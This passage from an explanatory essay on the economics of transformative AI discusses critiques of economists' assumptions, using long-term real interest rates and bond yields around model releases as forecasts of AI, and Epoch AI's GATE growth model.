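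Acemoglu's 2024 paper looks more like a product of the profession's caution about predicting large effects from AI than the cause of it. Others blame the paper, arguing that such a low estimate from an eminent economist made anyone who expected a large effect afraid to say so. The timing doesn't support this. Another economist pointed out that colleagues were dismissing large effects on jobs well before the paper appeared, and the NBER workshop and most of Jones's work on the subject came after it.

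Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues more broadly that economists' models rely on assumptions so familiar that nobody states them, and that advanced AI would break these assumptions. One example is comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on surgery. Economists sometimes use this reasoning to argue that people will always have work. But an AI system that can run a second copy of itself doesn't have to give up surgery to type. The only added cost is the extra computing, and nobody would hire a person who cost more than that. The theory of comparative advantage would still be true, but Kulveit suggests that the resulting wage could be ten thousand times below the minimum wage.

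Kulveit also questions whether human preferences would stay stable around AI that could shape them as parents shape a child's, whether property rights would survive a large shift in power, and whether AI systems might own capital and consume things themselves. If an analysis assumes the usual answer to ten such questions, and each answer has a 60% chance of being right, the whole analysis has only a 0.6% chance of holding (0.6¹⁰). This calculation is too harsh because it treats the ten questions as unrelated and assumes that a wrong answer to any of them would overturn the result. As one reader objected, forecasts of explosive growth or of a falling share of income for workers don't obviously fail if AI systems also consume.

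Some of the NBER authors did take up these questions. As Agrawal and colleagues describe, Hadfield and Koh consider AI systems as independent economic actors, and Shahidi and co-authors ask what happens to firms when AI makes it almost free to find trading partners and agree terms. Kulveit's criticism holds up better on preferences. Ludwig and co-authors study how algorithms could help people choose what they truly want, which presumes that people have true preferences the algorithms don't create.

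Growiec and Prettner go further and replace the usual division between capital and labour. Their production function is

Y = F(X, S)

where X, or hardware, is everything that performs physical actions, including machines and human muscle, and S, or software, is everything that processes information, including human thought and computer programs. The economy needs both. Once programs can replace people in S, the supply of people no longer limits growth, as with the L + M formula in the first section.

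Steven Byrnes, also an AI safety researcher, blames the division they replaced, between labour and capital, for economists' blind spot. He argues that students learn to think of labour as people and capital as things people own. An AI system that could found companies, learn new skills and operate robots would behave like labour, but economists class it as capital because it isn't human, and reason about it as they would about a moulding machine.

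Byrnes also argues that the market for AI would never settle, because AI would behave like both labour and a manufactured product. A larger workforce doesn't permanently lower wages, since more people also find more things worth doing, while making more of a product lowers its cost because manufacturers learn from experience. Making more AI would therefore make it cheaper without making its work less valuable.

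An economically minded reader replied that a market can balance at every moment while supply and demand keep growing, and that shortages of chips or electricity could push costs back up. Economic theory can describe the AI that Byrnes has in mind, because the L + M formula treats machines as labour that people can manufacture. His complaint therefore applies better to economists' habits than to their theory. His evidence about those habits comes from conversations and public statements. One post he criticises weakens his complaint, because in it the economist Tyler Cowen writes that AI is partly labour, partly capital and partly higher productivity.

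The survey by Karger and colleagues gives a rough check on how much economics training matters. AI experts forecast higher growth than economists did, and training might explain some of that difference. But most AI experts also expected growth far below explosive rates, which economics training can't explain.

A more modest defence is that economists have little to calculate. In June 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart of scenarios in which AI raises growth slightly, makes goods almost unlimited or kills everyone. One defender argued that economics is about scarcity, so it cannot be applied to a world where everyone is dead and is of little use in one where intelligence is no longer scarce. With no data on either, models are guesses. This is reasonable for the two extreme outcomes, but not for the years before them. During a transition, chips, electricity and savings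 would all be scarce, and people would have to choose between consumption and investment.

### Fewer than a dozen economists?

One critic estimated that fewer than a dozen economists take transformative AI seriously, and Kulveit wished for more than five or ten. The NBER book alone has at least 28 authors, but counting them all is generous because the editors had told them what to assume. A stricter count would include only economists who have chosen to work on the subject. There are at least thirteen of these: Korinek, Suh, Trammell, Halperin, Mazlish, Maresca, Growiec, Prettner, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson, Jones, Jones's co-author Christopher Tonetti, and Tom Houlden, who has extended Jones's model. This list is far from complete, so the critic's estimate is wrong, although the group is still a tiny part of the profession. One economist called the estimate far too low, and another agreed but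 replied that the subject remains a niche.

Evidence about careers is thinner. Growiec told an AI safety seminar in February 2026 that he had only recently moved from long-run growth to transformative AI. He was already a professor when he did so, and he also advises Poland's central bank. A younger economist who needs to publish in well-known journals to get a permanent post would risk more by making the same move. Stanford may be the best place to try, since Jones and Brynjolfsson have recruited postdoctoral researchers to work on AI there and graduate students can take a summer course on the economics of transformative AI. One researcher in the field says that European departments tend to spend AI funding on hiring traditional labour economists.

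### How technology forecasters publish

Technology forecasters don't need to publish in economics journals to advance their careers, and they rarely do. Few of the best known trained as macroeconomists. Cotra studied computer science, and Kokotajlo studied philosophy. Growiec and Prettner's bibliography lists Cotra's updated forecast as a post on a forum for AI alignment researchers and Davidson's two studies as reports from Open Philanthropy.

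Publishing forecasts without peer review has the advantage of speed. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved forward by about two years, so a forecast that spent those eight months in review would have been out of date when it appeared.

One drawback of publishing AI forecasts without peer review is that no macroeconomist has to approve them. A referee from that field would probably have asked Cotra or Dean what interest rate they assumed in their spending paths. Errors can also last longer. Houlden published his extension of Jones's model as a forum post, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, and in August 2025 added a note that faulty code had produced the wrong results for how long society should pause AI development. Peer review doesn't always catch errors, however. The April 2026 version of Growiec and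 Prettner's paper still gives the acceptable risk as 0.0028% in one place, a hundredth of the correct figure.

Forecasters are also more likely than economists to ask when transformative AI will arrive. Growiec and Prettner collect five predictions of the year: 2027, 2030, 2033, 2040 and 2047. Such predictions are easy to compare, and people can eventually check which was right. But a forecaster can predict a year without saying how much people would have to save before then, and an economist can forecast growth without saying when AI will gain particular abilities.

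### Who pays for work that crosses the line

A small number of funders support much of this work:

| Work | Funders and sponsors |
|---|---|
| NBER conference of 2023, with Jones's paper | Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub |
| NBER workshop of 2025 and the book | Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Microsoft |
| Growiec and Prettner | National Science Centre, a Polish state agency |
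| *The Digitalist Papers*, volume 2 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Project Liberty Institute |
| Davidson's reports | Open Philanthropy |

The fourth entry is a collection of 21 essays on the economics of transformative AI, announced in Project Liberty Institute's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"* (2025). Both NBER meetings drew on the same Sloan grant, so a decision by one foundation could affect much of the mainstream work. Transformative AI is also not a fixed topic at the NBER. The organisers chose China as the theme for its tenth annual AI conference, in September 2026, which also has Sloan funding, according to NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

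Funders' needs probably influence which questions researchers study. A grant-maker like Open Philanthropy that wants to reduce the dangers of AI needs to know how much time it has, which helps to explain why it paid for forecasts of dates and speeds. Microsoft has a more obvious interest, because it sells AI. That interest doesn't seem to have kept unwelcome conclusions out of the NBER book. Athey and Morton argue there that monopolistic AI companies could leave whole countries worse off, and Jones's main estimate is that society should spend about 16% of GDP a year on reducing the risk of extinction.

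## Interest rates as a market forecast of transformative AI

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using long-term real interest rates as a forecast of transformative AI, since anyone who buys a 30-year government bond is betting on the next 30 years. They argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, these rates would already be high. Rates were low, so investors evidently didn't expect it soon.

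The argument covers both outcomes in the paper's definition of transformative AI, growth above 30% a year and human extinction. People have little reason to save if they expect to be far richer or to die soon, so either expectation reduces saving and raises the real interest rate. Share prices are harder to interpret, because extinction would make shares worthless, while a boom would increase both profits and the interest rate that investors use to discount them.

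The US 30-year real rate was still below zero in March 2022 but ended the year at 1.6%, and it averaged 0.7% over the year. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong.

### A worked example

Under the Ramsey rule, if impatience (ρ) is 1%, σ is 1, and everyone is certain that consumption will grow by 2% next year, the real interest rate is 3%.

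Now suppose there is a 10% chance of 30% growth next year and a 90% chance of 2%. Average growth is 4.8%, which seems to imply a rate of 5.8%. The correct answer is about 5.5%, because savers care about how much an extra dollar will be worth to them, and this is the quantity to average. With σ at 1, a dollar next year is worth e^(−0.02), or 0.980, of its present value to them after 2% growth, and e^(−0.30), or 0.741, after 30% growth. Then

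average value = 0.9 × 0.980 + 0.1 × 0.741 = 0.956

r = 1% − ln(0.956) = 5.5%

(These rates compound continuously. With yearly compounding, the answer is 5.3%.)

People give the ordinary outcome more weight than its probability because that is when they will most need the money. They therefore save a little in case the boom doesn't come, which lowers the rate by 0.3 percentage points. This *precautionary saving* lowers the rate more when σ is higher. With σ at 2, the same gamble gives a rate of 9.4% instead of 10.6%.

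Extinction risk raises interest rates more than an equal chance of a growth boom does. A dollar is worth nothing if nobody is alive to spend it, so a 1% risk of extinction next year reduces its average value by 1%. If survivors are certain to see 2% growth, that risk raises the interest rate from 3% to 4.0%, and a 10% risk raises it to 13.5%. Each percentage point of yearly risk therefore adds about one point to the rate. A 10% chance of a boom adds only 2.5 points, because a year of 30% growth reduces the value of a dollar by only about a quarter.

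Some readers doubted that people who fear extinction would stop saving, since they might prefer to plan for the futures in which they survive. The best evidence shows that people respond to changes in their own life expectancy. Chow and colleagues cite a study in Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. There is almost no evidence on how people respond to a risk that everyone shares. A disaster that most people expected to survive would probably lower real rates, because they would save to get through it.

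### From AI timelines to a 30-year rate

The yield on a 30-year bond depends on what people expect in every year until it matures. Chow and colleagues assume that transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. Until it arrives, the economy grows by 1.8% a year. When it arrives, there is a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year and stays there. If people thought transformative AI impossible, the 30-year real rate in this model would be 2.8%.

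| Probability of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (based on Cotra's 2022 forecast) | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

The predicted rise in the real interest rate is close to the average yearly probability that transformative AI arrives. With Cotra's forecast, that probability averages 3.3% over the 30 years, and the rate rises by 3.1 percentage points. Ten years of 30% growth would make people about 14 times richer, so an extra dollar would be worth about as much to them as 7 cents is now. A long bond's payout would therefore be worth almost as little after a lasting boom as after extinction. Raising the chance that AI causes extinction from 0% to 100% increases the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. A high real rate would be a sign that investors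 expected drastic change, but it wouldn't show whether they expected a boom or extinction.

The same arithmetic makes long-term rates a poor gauge of small probabilities. In the worked example, a one-time 10% chance that growth jumps permanently to 30% next year would raise the one-year rate by 2.5 points but the 30-year rate by only about 0.35 points.

Halperin noted in a Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), that the 30-year real rate had reached 2.75% by 31 March 2026, its highest level in 20 to 25 years. He still thought markets did not expect growth of 30%, or even 10%, but said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5%.

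In the 2023 model, the rate is almost exactly 2.75% if transformative AI is impossible. But the model's rate was too high at the end of 2022, when the actual rate was 1.6%. The actual rate has since risen by 1.15 points to 2.75%, and the model gives about the same rise for a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. The same bond yield is therefore compatible with no chance or a 20% chance, depending on whether its level or its rise is compared with the model. Inflation, public debt and other influences on rates add further uncertainty.

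### Better goods and unequal gains

These calculations assume that growth makes an extra dollar less valuable to the people who trade bonds. Nicholas Decker, whose objection appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), points out that growth also brings better things to buy. Television sets, for example, became much better as well as cheaper. If AI led to a treatment that added decades of healthy life, people might save more today so that they could buy it when it went on sale, and interest rates could fall.

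Chow and colleagues, in the paper that grew out of their original post, accept that new goods could keep the value of an extra dollar high however much people consumed. A boom would then leave real rates unchanged, although a risk of extinction would still raise them. A boom would also have no effect if people cared only about their consumption relative to everyone else's. But new goods have accompanied growth throughout modern history, so any historical link between growth and interest rates already reflects the usual effect of new goods. Decker's objection would overturn the forecast only if AI improved what people can buy, relative to how much they can buy, much more than past growth did.

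Unequal gains are a more serious difficulty, because if only a small group expects to get rich, everyone else may go on saving as before. Chow and colleagues replied that asset prices roughly reflect investors' views weighted by their wealth, so people who expect to get rich, and therefore want to spend early, would have the most influence on prices. They also doubted that the whole economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting most people.

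Maresca's 2026 model, in which the safe interest rate falls to near zero during a boom, is a counterexample. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) explains how this can happen. AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares, while the households that determine the price of safe bonds may miss those gains and find their work worth less. These households expect to consume less even though the economy as a whole consumes more, so they want to save. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution, the effect on yields is negative but small at every maturity, even if AI spreads very quickly. Low rates would then be compatible with a boom that everyone expected. The disagreement is about whether the people who expect to gain from AI also set the price of safe bonds.

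### The historical link between growth and real rates

In theory, rates could move either way, so the historical record matters. Chow and colleagues compared growth with the yields on inflation-linked bonds, which measure the real interest rate directly. The longest series are from Britain (since 1985), Canada (1991), Australia (1995) and the United States (1999). Higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Chow and colleagues also estimated real rates from ordinary bonds, using surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries.

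When forecasters expected long-run growth to be one percentage point higher, the real rate was between 0.2 and 1 point higher. The average was 0.53, which corresponds to a σ of about half the value in the worked example. Expected growth explained only 21% to 27% of the variation in the level of inflation-linked yields, and only about 1% of the variation in real rates estimated from the surveys.

Several earlier studies, including one by James Hamilton and three co-authors in 2016, had found a modest or even negative link. In September 2026, the economist Menzie Chinn's Econbrowser post *High Real Interest Rates Because of Incipient Rapid Growth?* used a chart from Hamilton's study to question the claim that real rates were high because rapid growth was coming. Chinn noted that the link is clear in a simple theoretical model but less so in the data.

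Chow and colleagues partly attribute the older results to the use of short-term interest rates, which tend to be high when central banks are slowing the economy. Many studies also estimated expected inflation from past inflation. In September 2023, that method would have put expected inflation for the following year at 3.7%, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. An error of one percentage point in the real rate could easily hide an effect of half a point.

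The newer evidence has weaknesses too. The 10- and 20-year periods overlap, and both growth and real rates have gradually fallen over the decades, so dozens of points on a chart may mostly reflect one shared trend. The researchers also compared changes in rates with changes in expected growth, which should remove much of that trend, and still found a positive link. They planned to establish causation by using patent announcements as unexpected good news about growth, but had not finished that work in the November 2023 version.

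One critic suggested that good investment opportunities might explain the correlation, because companies borrow more to exploit them, which raises interest rates, and growth follows. Halperin agrees that demand for capital matters, and said in the Mercatus Center interview that borrowing to build data centres was probably already raising rates. Under either explanation, investors who expected a boom would push rates up, so the forecast stays the same.

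The weakness of the link matters less if the boom is larger. If growth rose from 2% to 4%, the historical estimates imply that real rates would rise by 0.4 to 2 points, which other influences could easily hide. Even the lowest estimate implies a rise of more than 5 points if growth went from 2% to 30%. That extrapolation goes far beyond the data, but it explains why a noisy relationship could still rule out the most extreme expectations.

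According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version again finds that medium-term real rates are higher where people expect faster growth, and where growth later turns out faster. It also recognises that AI could lower real rates by making the future more uncertain, which would increase precautionary saving. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* contrasts the large effect on interest rates in this paper with a newer model based on AI companies' investment, in which people save heavily in case the boom doesn't continue and interest rates rise only moderately. The newer model leaves out the dangers of AI, so it doesn't show how a risk of extinction would affect rates.

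### Whether traders can profit from being right

Transformative AI might come even if investors don't expect it, but Chow and colleagues argue that investors' opinion deserves weight because mistakes would be so expensive. If long-term real rates ought to be 3 percentage points higher, US government bonds maturing in more than ten years were overpriced by about $1 trillion at the end of 2022. Anyone who realised this could make a very large profit by betting against the bonds.

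Critics replied that the fortune might be useless. If an asset paid $100 the day after transformative AI arrived, its owner would by then be either dead or so rich that $100 hardly mattered, so nobody would pay for it the day before, or the day before that. Similarly, a bet on higher interest rates pays off in time only if other investors change their minds well before transformative AI arrives. A few well-informed traders therefore have little reason to correct the price. They could spend more of their own money, but moving world interest rates would take tens of millions of people saving less. On this view, real rates reflect the beliefs of prosperous savers in general more than the judgement of the best-informed investors.

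Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They thought the market would fail to react only if AI went from harmless to fatal almost overnight. They also pointed out that a pessimist can gain by borrowing cheaply and spending the money now, without waiting for the market to react. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year, and otherwise expects the same income as today, should borrow at any interest rate below 100%. This makes sense for one person, but lenders limit how much anyone can borrow, so such borrowing wouldn't move interest rates much.

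Investors who expect powerful AI bet on it, mostly by buying shares in AI and chip companies, because they think property may still matter after it arrives. That weakens the claim that nobody can profit. But these investors control too little money to set interest rates in the far larger bond market. Low real rates in 2022 were therefore good evidence that most savers didn't expect transformative AI, but much weaker evidence that it wasn't coming.

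The examples of market foresight that Chow and colleagues give don't close that gap, because they show investors working out something that had already happened, whereas pricing a 30-year bond requires a forecast. After the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, investors seem to have identified the responsible company before any official finding. In 1954, shares in lithium producers rose by 461% after the first hydrogen bomb tests, although the use of lithium was secret.

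### Saving to secure a share of AI

In the argument so far, people who expect a boom save less. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* gives them a reason to save more, yet interest rates rise even further. In this model, AI takes over all human work when it arrives, and the wages that people used to earn go to whoever controls the machines. A household's share depends on how much capital it owns at that moment:

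share of AI labour ∝ (household's capital / average capital)^λ

If λ is 0, every household gets the same share of AI labour, and the model is equivalent to Chow and colleagues' model without extinction. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour, and if λ is 4, it gets about 46% more. In the model, growth rises to 30% once AI arrives, and σ is 1. Maresca took the probability of arrival in each year from either Cotra's forecasts or Metaculus.

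| Timeline | One-year rate, λ = 0 | One-year rate, λ = 1 | 30-year rate, λ = 0 | 30-year rate, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 3.05% | 9.85% | 7.21% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | 3.07% | 16.34% | 5.66% | 12.47% |

Most of the effect appears as soon as wealth matters at all, and raising λ from 1 to 4 adds only 1 to 2 percentage points to the one-year rate. The Metaculus timeline has the larger effect because it puts more probability on the next few years.

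Households at first save about 80% of everything the economy produces. Without the competition, they would spend the first 5 to 12 years consuming more than the economy produces. The extra saving doesn't increase any household's share, because all households in the model are identical and save the same amount. They would all be better off if they could agree to save less.

Normally, so much saving would push interest rates down, and the return on capital does fall. The interest rate stays high because only capital counts towards a household's share of AI labour. Someone who lends money instead of buying capital gives up a chance of a larger share, and wants 10% to 16% a year to make up for it. If bonds counted too, lenders would need no such compensation, and the interest rate would fall along with the return on capital. The result depends on the model's assumption about which kinds of wealth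 give people control over AI, and the model does not specify how people would compete for that control.

Maresca acknowledges that the saving rates are extreme and that most households probably don't hold the beliefs in the model. The model also fixes the total quantity of AI labour, so one household's gain is always another's loss. If people could build more AI, part of that saving would go into expanding the total, and they would have less reason to compete for shares.

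AI's arrival date doesn't respond to the extra saving either, although Maresca notes that investment in research would probably affect it. Chow and colleagues also fix their timelines in advance, so neither model calculates how the interest rate it derives from a timeline would change that timeline.

### Bond yields around major model releases

The level of interest rates depends on many things, but their movements around AI news might be easier to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi, whose study first circulated in July 2025 as *Pricing Transformative AI*, examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They tracked the yields on ordinary and inflation-linked US government bonds for up to 30 trading days before and after each date. Because many of these periods overlap, they used a regression that lets several releases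 contribute to the same day's change. They repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years.

Yields fell around the model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers had already seen the model. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, randomly chosen dates gave a result this extreme about 4% of the time with windows of 15 days on each side, and 13% with windows of 30 days.

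The researchers classified each release by whether Metaculus forecasters then expected general AI sooner or later than before. They expected it sooner after 17 releases and later after 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases, and in the shorter windows random dates produced a fall as large less than 1% of the time. Yields did not clearly change around the other 13. Under the standard argument, rates should instead rise when people expect AI sooner.

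The pattern holds when any single release date is removed, which matters because GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Removing certain sets of two or three dates makes it statistically insignificant, though yields still fall. Sixteen of the release dates were in 2025, so even the shorter windows cover nearly every trading day of that year. The regression can separate the overlapping effects only if each release affects yields in much the same way.

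In a standard model, the results imply large changes in investors' beliefs. With σ at 2, each release would have lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or about 1.5 points across all 30 releases. Alternatively, each would have lowered the yearly probability investors assigned to an extreme outcome, either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters, by 0.098 points, or 2.9 points in total. That probability would then have had to start at 2.9% or higher, which is hard to reconcile with the very low real interest rates of 2022.

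Comparing ordinary and inflation-linked bonds also tests whether extreme outcomes explain all of the movement in bond prices. Extinction would make both kinds of bond worthless, so a change in its probability should move both prices by the same proportion. Around the releases, ordinary long-term bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked ones, so at least part of the movement must have another cause, possibly lower expected inflation.

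Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations in which good news about AI lowers yields without lowering expected growth. One is the mechanism in Maresca's 2026 model. In another, from the economist Ricardo Caballero, the gains from AI go mainly to wealthy households, which save more of what they have, and the extra saving lowers interest rates. Both explanations depend on gains for investors, but the S&P 500 and the shares of the chip-maker Nvidia mostly moved no more than around random dates. This is only weak evidence against the explanations, because share prices fluctuate so much that a moderate effect would be hard to detect.

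A third explanation, from Howard Kung and co-authors, is that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. If so, the cost of insuring against a US default should have fallen around the releases, but it showed no strong pattern. In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, the asset manager PIMCO attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields to a lower *term premium*, the extra return that investors want for holding long bonds. That half reflects investors' greater willingness to hold long bonds and doesn't necessarily mean they expected lower short-term rates.

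None of these explanations accounts for the lack of a rise after disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest those releases weren't really bad news. Metaculus also asked whether human-level AI would exist before 2040, and the average probability rose by 0.5 percentage points even around the disappointing releases, compared with 1.3 points around the others.

A follow-up study by Daniel Björkegren may help to distinguish the explanations. He found that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open models, which anyone could download. One would expect this if closed models concentrated the gains from AI and open ones spread them more widely, but the finding rests on even fewer releases of each kind.

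If good news about AI lowers long-term rates, the interest-rate step of the loop in the first section would speed up AI development instead of slowing it down. Yields on corporate bonds also fell around the releases that brought expectations forward, so companies could borrow slightly more cheaply. But in the earlier illustration, a fall of 0.1 percentage points would reduce the yearly cost of a power plant by only about 1.4%, and the cost of chips by about 0.3%.

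## GATE, a model that joins AI development to the economy

GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, calculates the arrival date of transformative AI, along with output, saving and investment in computing. The bond-market studies instead take that date as given and work out an interest rate from it. The research group Epoch AI released GATE in March 2025, with an online version that lets anyone change the assumptions.

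In GATE, the economy spends part of its output on chips and research, which increase effective compute. Effective compute determines how many tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" it supplies. Digital workers raise output, and an imaginary planner divides that output between consumption and further investment.

### Integrated assessment, from climate to AI

Epoch AI calls GATE an *integrated assessment model*, a term from climate economics. Such a model joins an economic model to one from another science, so that each affects the other. The best known is DICE, which William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, developed from the early 1990s and which helped to earn him a Nobel prize in 2018. In DICE, production releases carbon dioxide, the carbon warms the planet, and the warming reduces production. The 2016 version of the last step is

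share of output lost = 0.00236 × (warming in °C)²

Warming of 3°C therefore reduces output by about 2.1%. A planner decides how much the world saves and how far it cuts emissions, weighing consumption today against consumption later.

GATE has the same structure as DICE, with AI development in place of the climate. The two models also share weaknesses. DICE depends heavily on its damage formula, and GATE on a formula that turns computing power into automated tasks, but there is little evidence for either formula. Both models also depend on how much the planner values the future. When the economist Nicholas Stern reviewed climate policy in 2006 using a much lower discount rate than Nordhaus had, he recommended much faster cuts in emissions.

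Unlike DICE, GATE has a feedback loop that reinforces itself, because more AI produces more output to spend on AI. In DICE, climate damage slows the growth that causes it, so the loop partly corrects itself. Nordhaus also used DICE to compare the best climate policy with a baseline in which governments do little. GATE's standard run includes only the planner's best choice, which real companies and savers may not make.

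### Chips and research

Let H be the number of computations a year that one dollar of chips can perform, about 10^18 at the start of 2025. Research improves it according to

growth of H = θ × R^λ / H^φ

This is the research equation from the first section, with dollars of research spending, R, in place of researchers. The constant θ makes the equation fit recent progress. Software efficiency, S, follows an equation of the same form. At the start, H grows by 27.5% a year and S by 70%. Growth in both slows as they approach ceilings, which Epoch AI sets at 100,000 times the 2025 level for hardware and 10,000 times for software.

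Epoch AI lists the returns to research, λ/φ, among GATE's most important parameters, but its two descriptions of the model give different values. The documentation gives 1.25 for software, while the values in the technical paper give 0.44 (0.14/0.32). This is probably because the first figure measures the return to researchers' effort and the second measures the return to spending, some of which only raises the price of research.

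The stock of chips, Q, changes each year by

change in Q = I × H − 0.3 × Q

where I is the value of new chips at their ordinary price, and 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete. Effective compute is then C = Q × S. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware improves only new ones.

Buying many chips quickly costs much more than the ordinary price, because factories and suppliers can't expand overnight. If x is the year's purchases as a fraction of the existing stock, the default settings imply that

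average price paid = ((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) / 8x times the ordinary price

Increasing the stock of chips by half costs 3.75 times the ordinary price, doubling it costs 10 times, and tripling it costs 39 times.

### Tasks and digital workers

The planner divides effective compute between training AI systems and running them. GATE simplifies training to a single run that never stops growing, which had reached 5 × 10^25 operations at the start of 2025. Letting a system work on a problem for longer can make up for a smaller training run. By default, the extra time can make a system at most as capable as one trained with about 300 times as much compute.

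With that allowance included in C_T, the training compute, the share of tasks that AI can do is

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C_T − 30.6) / (36.5 − 30.6)

AI can do 10% of tasks until C_T passes 10^30.6, and all of them once it reaches 10^36.5. The upper threshold comes from Cotra's 2020 report. Between the two, every tenfold increase in training compute automates another 15% of tasks. C_T starts at about 10^28.2, so it has to grow more than 200-fold before AI can do any new task. The planner therefore has to invest heavily before seeing any return.

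The number of digital workers on task i is

N_i = C_i / R_i

where C_i is the compute that the planner assigns to running AI on the task and R_i is the amount needed to match one person. R_i rises from 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task, based on early software for reading printed characters, to 10^24 for the hardest, based on estimates for the human brain. At 2025 prices, one digital worker would need a tenth of a cent's worth of chips for the easiest task and $1 million worth for the hardest. A task 30% of the way up the ranking would need only 50 cents' worth, though up to 100,000 times as much if AI could manage it only by working for longer.

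### Output and the planner's choice

Output comes from labour and ordinary capital:

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

Y, A and K mean the same as in the first section, but A never changes. T is the economy's total labour, which combines the work done on every task:

T = (average of T_i^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

T_i is the number of people working on task i, plus the number of digital workers if AI can do the task. The parameter ρ is −0.65, which is negative, so tasks complement one another, as Acemoglu also assumes. Economists call the resulting bottlenecks *Baumol effects*. With unlimited AI labour for half of all tasks, T would rise about sixfold if the displaced people moved to the other half, and about threefold if they stopped working.

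The planner then divides output five ways, among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. The aim is to maximise

sum over all years of (welfare from that year's consumption) / 1.05^t

where t is the number of years from the start. The Ramsey rule's σ is set at 1.45. No formula gives the best plan, so a computer starts with a guess and keeps adjusting each year's choices in whatever direction improves the total, over a horizon of about 160 years.

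### One investment's path round the loop

If the planner spends an extra $1 billion on chips in a year when purchases already equal half the existing stock, the extra chips cost eight times the ordinary price. The money buys only as many chips as $125 million normally would. The planner can use these chips to train AI or to run it.

Suppose that enough purchases like this raise training compute by 10% when AI can do 30% of tasks. The share of tasks AI can do then rises by about 0.6 percentage points. If digital workers are plentiful, T rises by 2.3% and output by 1.5%. The model starts with a world economy of $110 trillion, so at that size the extra output is $1.6 trillion a year. If the planner reinvests 24% of this in AI, as in the model's first year, almost $400 billion is available for the next round.

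The same arithmetic explains most of GATE's explosive growth. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, the pace Korinek calculated, AI takes over another 15% of tasks every year. When AI already does 30% of tasks, this added automation makes output grow by about 35% a year, even before counting any new ordinary capital. GATE's headline growth rate therefore depends mainly on the task formula and on how long the planner can keep compute growing at that pace.

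The task formula also has the weakest supporting evidence. Epoch AI's *GATE* allows the requirement for full automation to range from 10^33 to 10^41 operations. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, AI could do every task after about 5 years at the low end, 8 at the default and 13 at the high end. An error in this number could shift an AI timeline by as much as any plausible error about interest rates.

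### Growth, and the settings behind it

GATE's headline result is the 30% annual growth by 2035 shown in Cunningham's table. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes how this growth arises and what happens when the model's settings change. Andrei Potlogea, an economist at the University of Edinburgh, and Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, both helped build GATE.

| Settings | Result |
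|---|---|
| Default | 23% growth in 2027 |
| Default, AI can do 30% of tasks | growth above 20% |
| Default, AI can do 50 to 70% of tasks | growth above 30% |
| Default | AI investment of about $25 trillion in 2025, or 24% of world output |
| Less research, uncertain investors | initial AI investment of about 15% of world output |
| Less research, uncertain investors, displaced workers can't switch tasks; AI can do 40% of tasks | 12% growth |

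The 20% and 12% growth figures come from different versions of the model, but people often quote the 12% without the model settings behind it. Cunningham lists it directly after the 20% result for 30% of tasks, so growth seems to fall as AI improves. Even in the more cautious version, growth becomes explosive around when AI can do every task.

Potlogea and Ho were surprised by how little the Baumol effects slowed growth. Even much stronger effects usually did not prevent a large acceleration, probably because the model assumes that displaced people can move at once to the tasks AI can't do, and that digital workers are very cheap for the first tasks AI automates. In practice, many of those tasks may need robots, which GATE leaves out.

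The near-term growth figures are clearly wrong as forecasts. Potlogea and Ho call 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and Epoch AI says the model's results are not its own forecasts. The results follow from a set of assumptions, and Epoch AI considers their general pattern more reliable than the particular numbers.

In a comment that Cunningham quotes, Erdil doubts the headline rate because he expects such growth to take longer to arrive and isn't sure the model is right. But he was talking about average US growth over ten years, while in GATE world growth reaches 30% by the end of a decade. Someone could consistently accept GATE's result and reject the headline rate as a ten-year US average.

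### Why nobody invests $25 trillion

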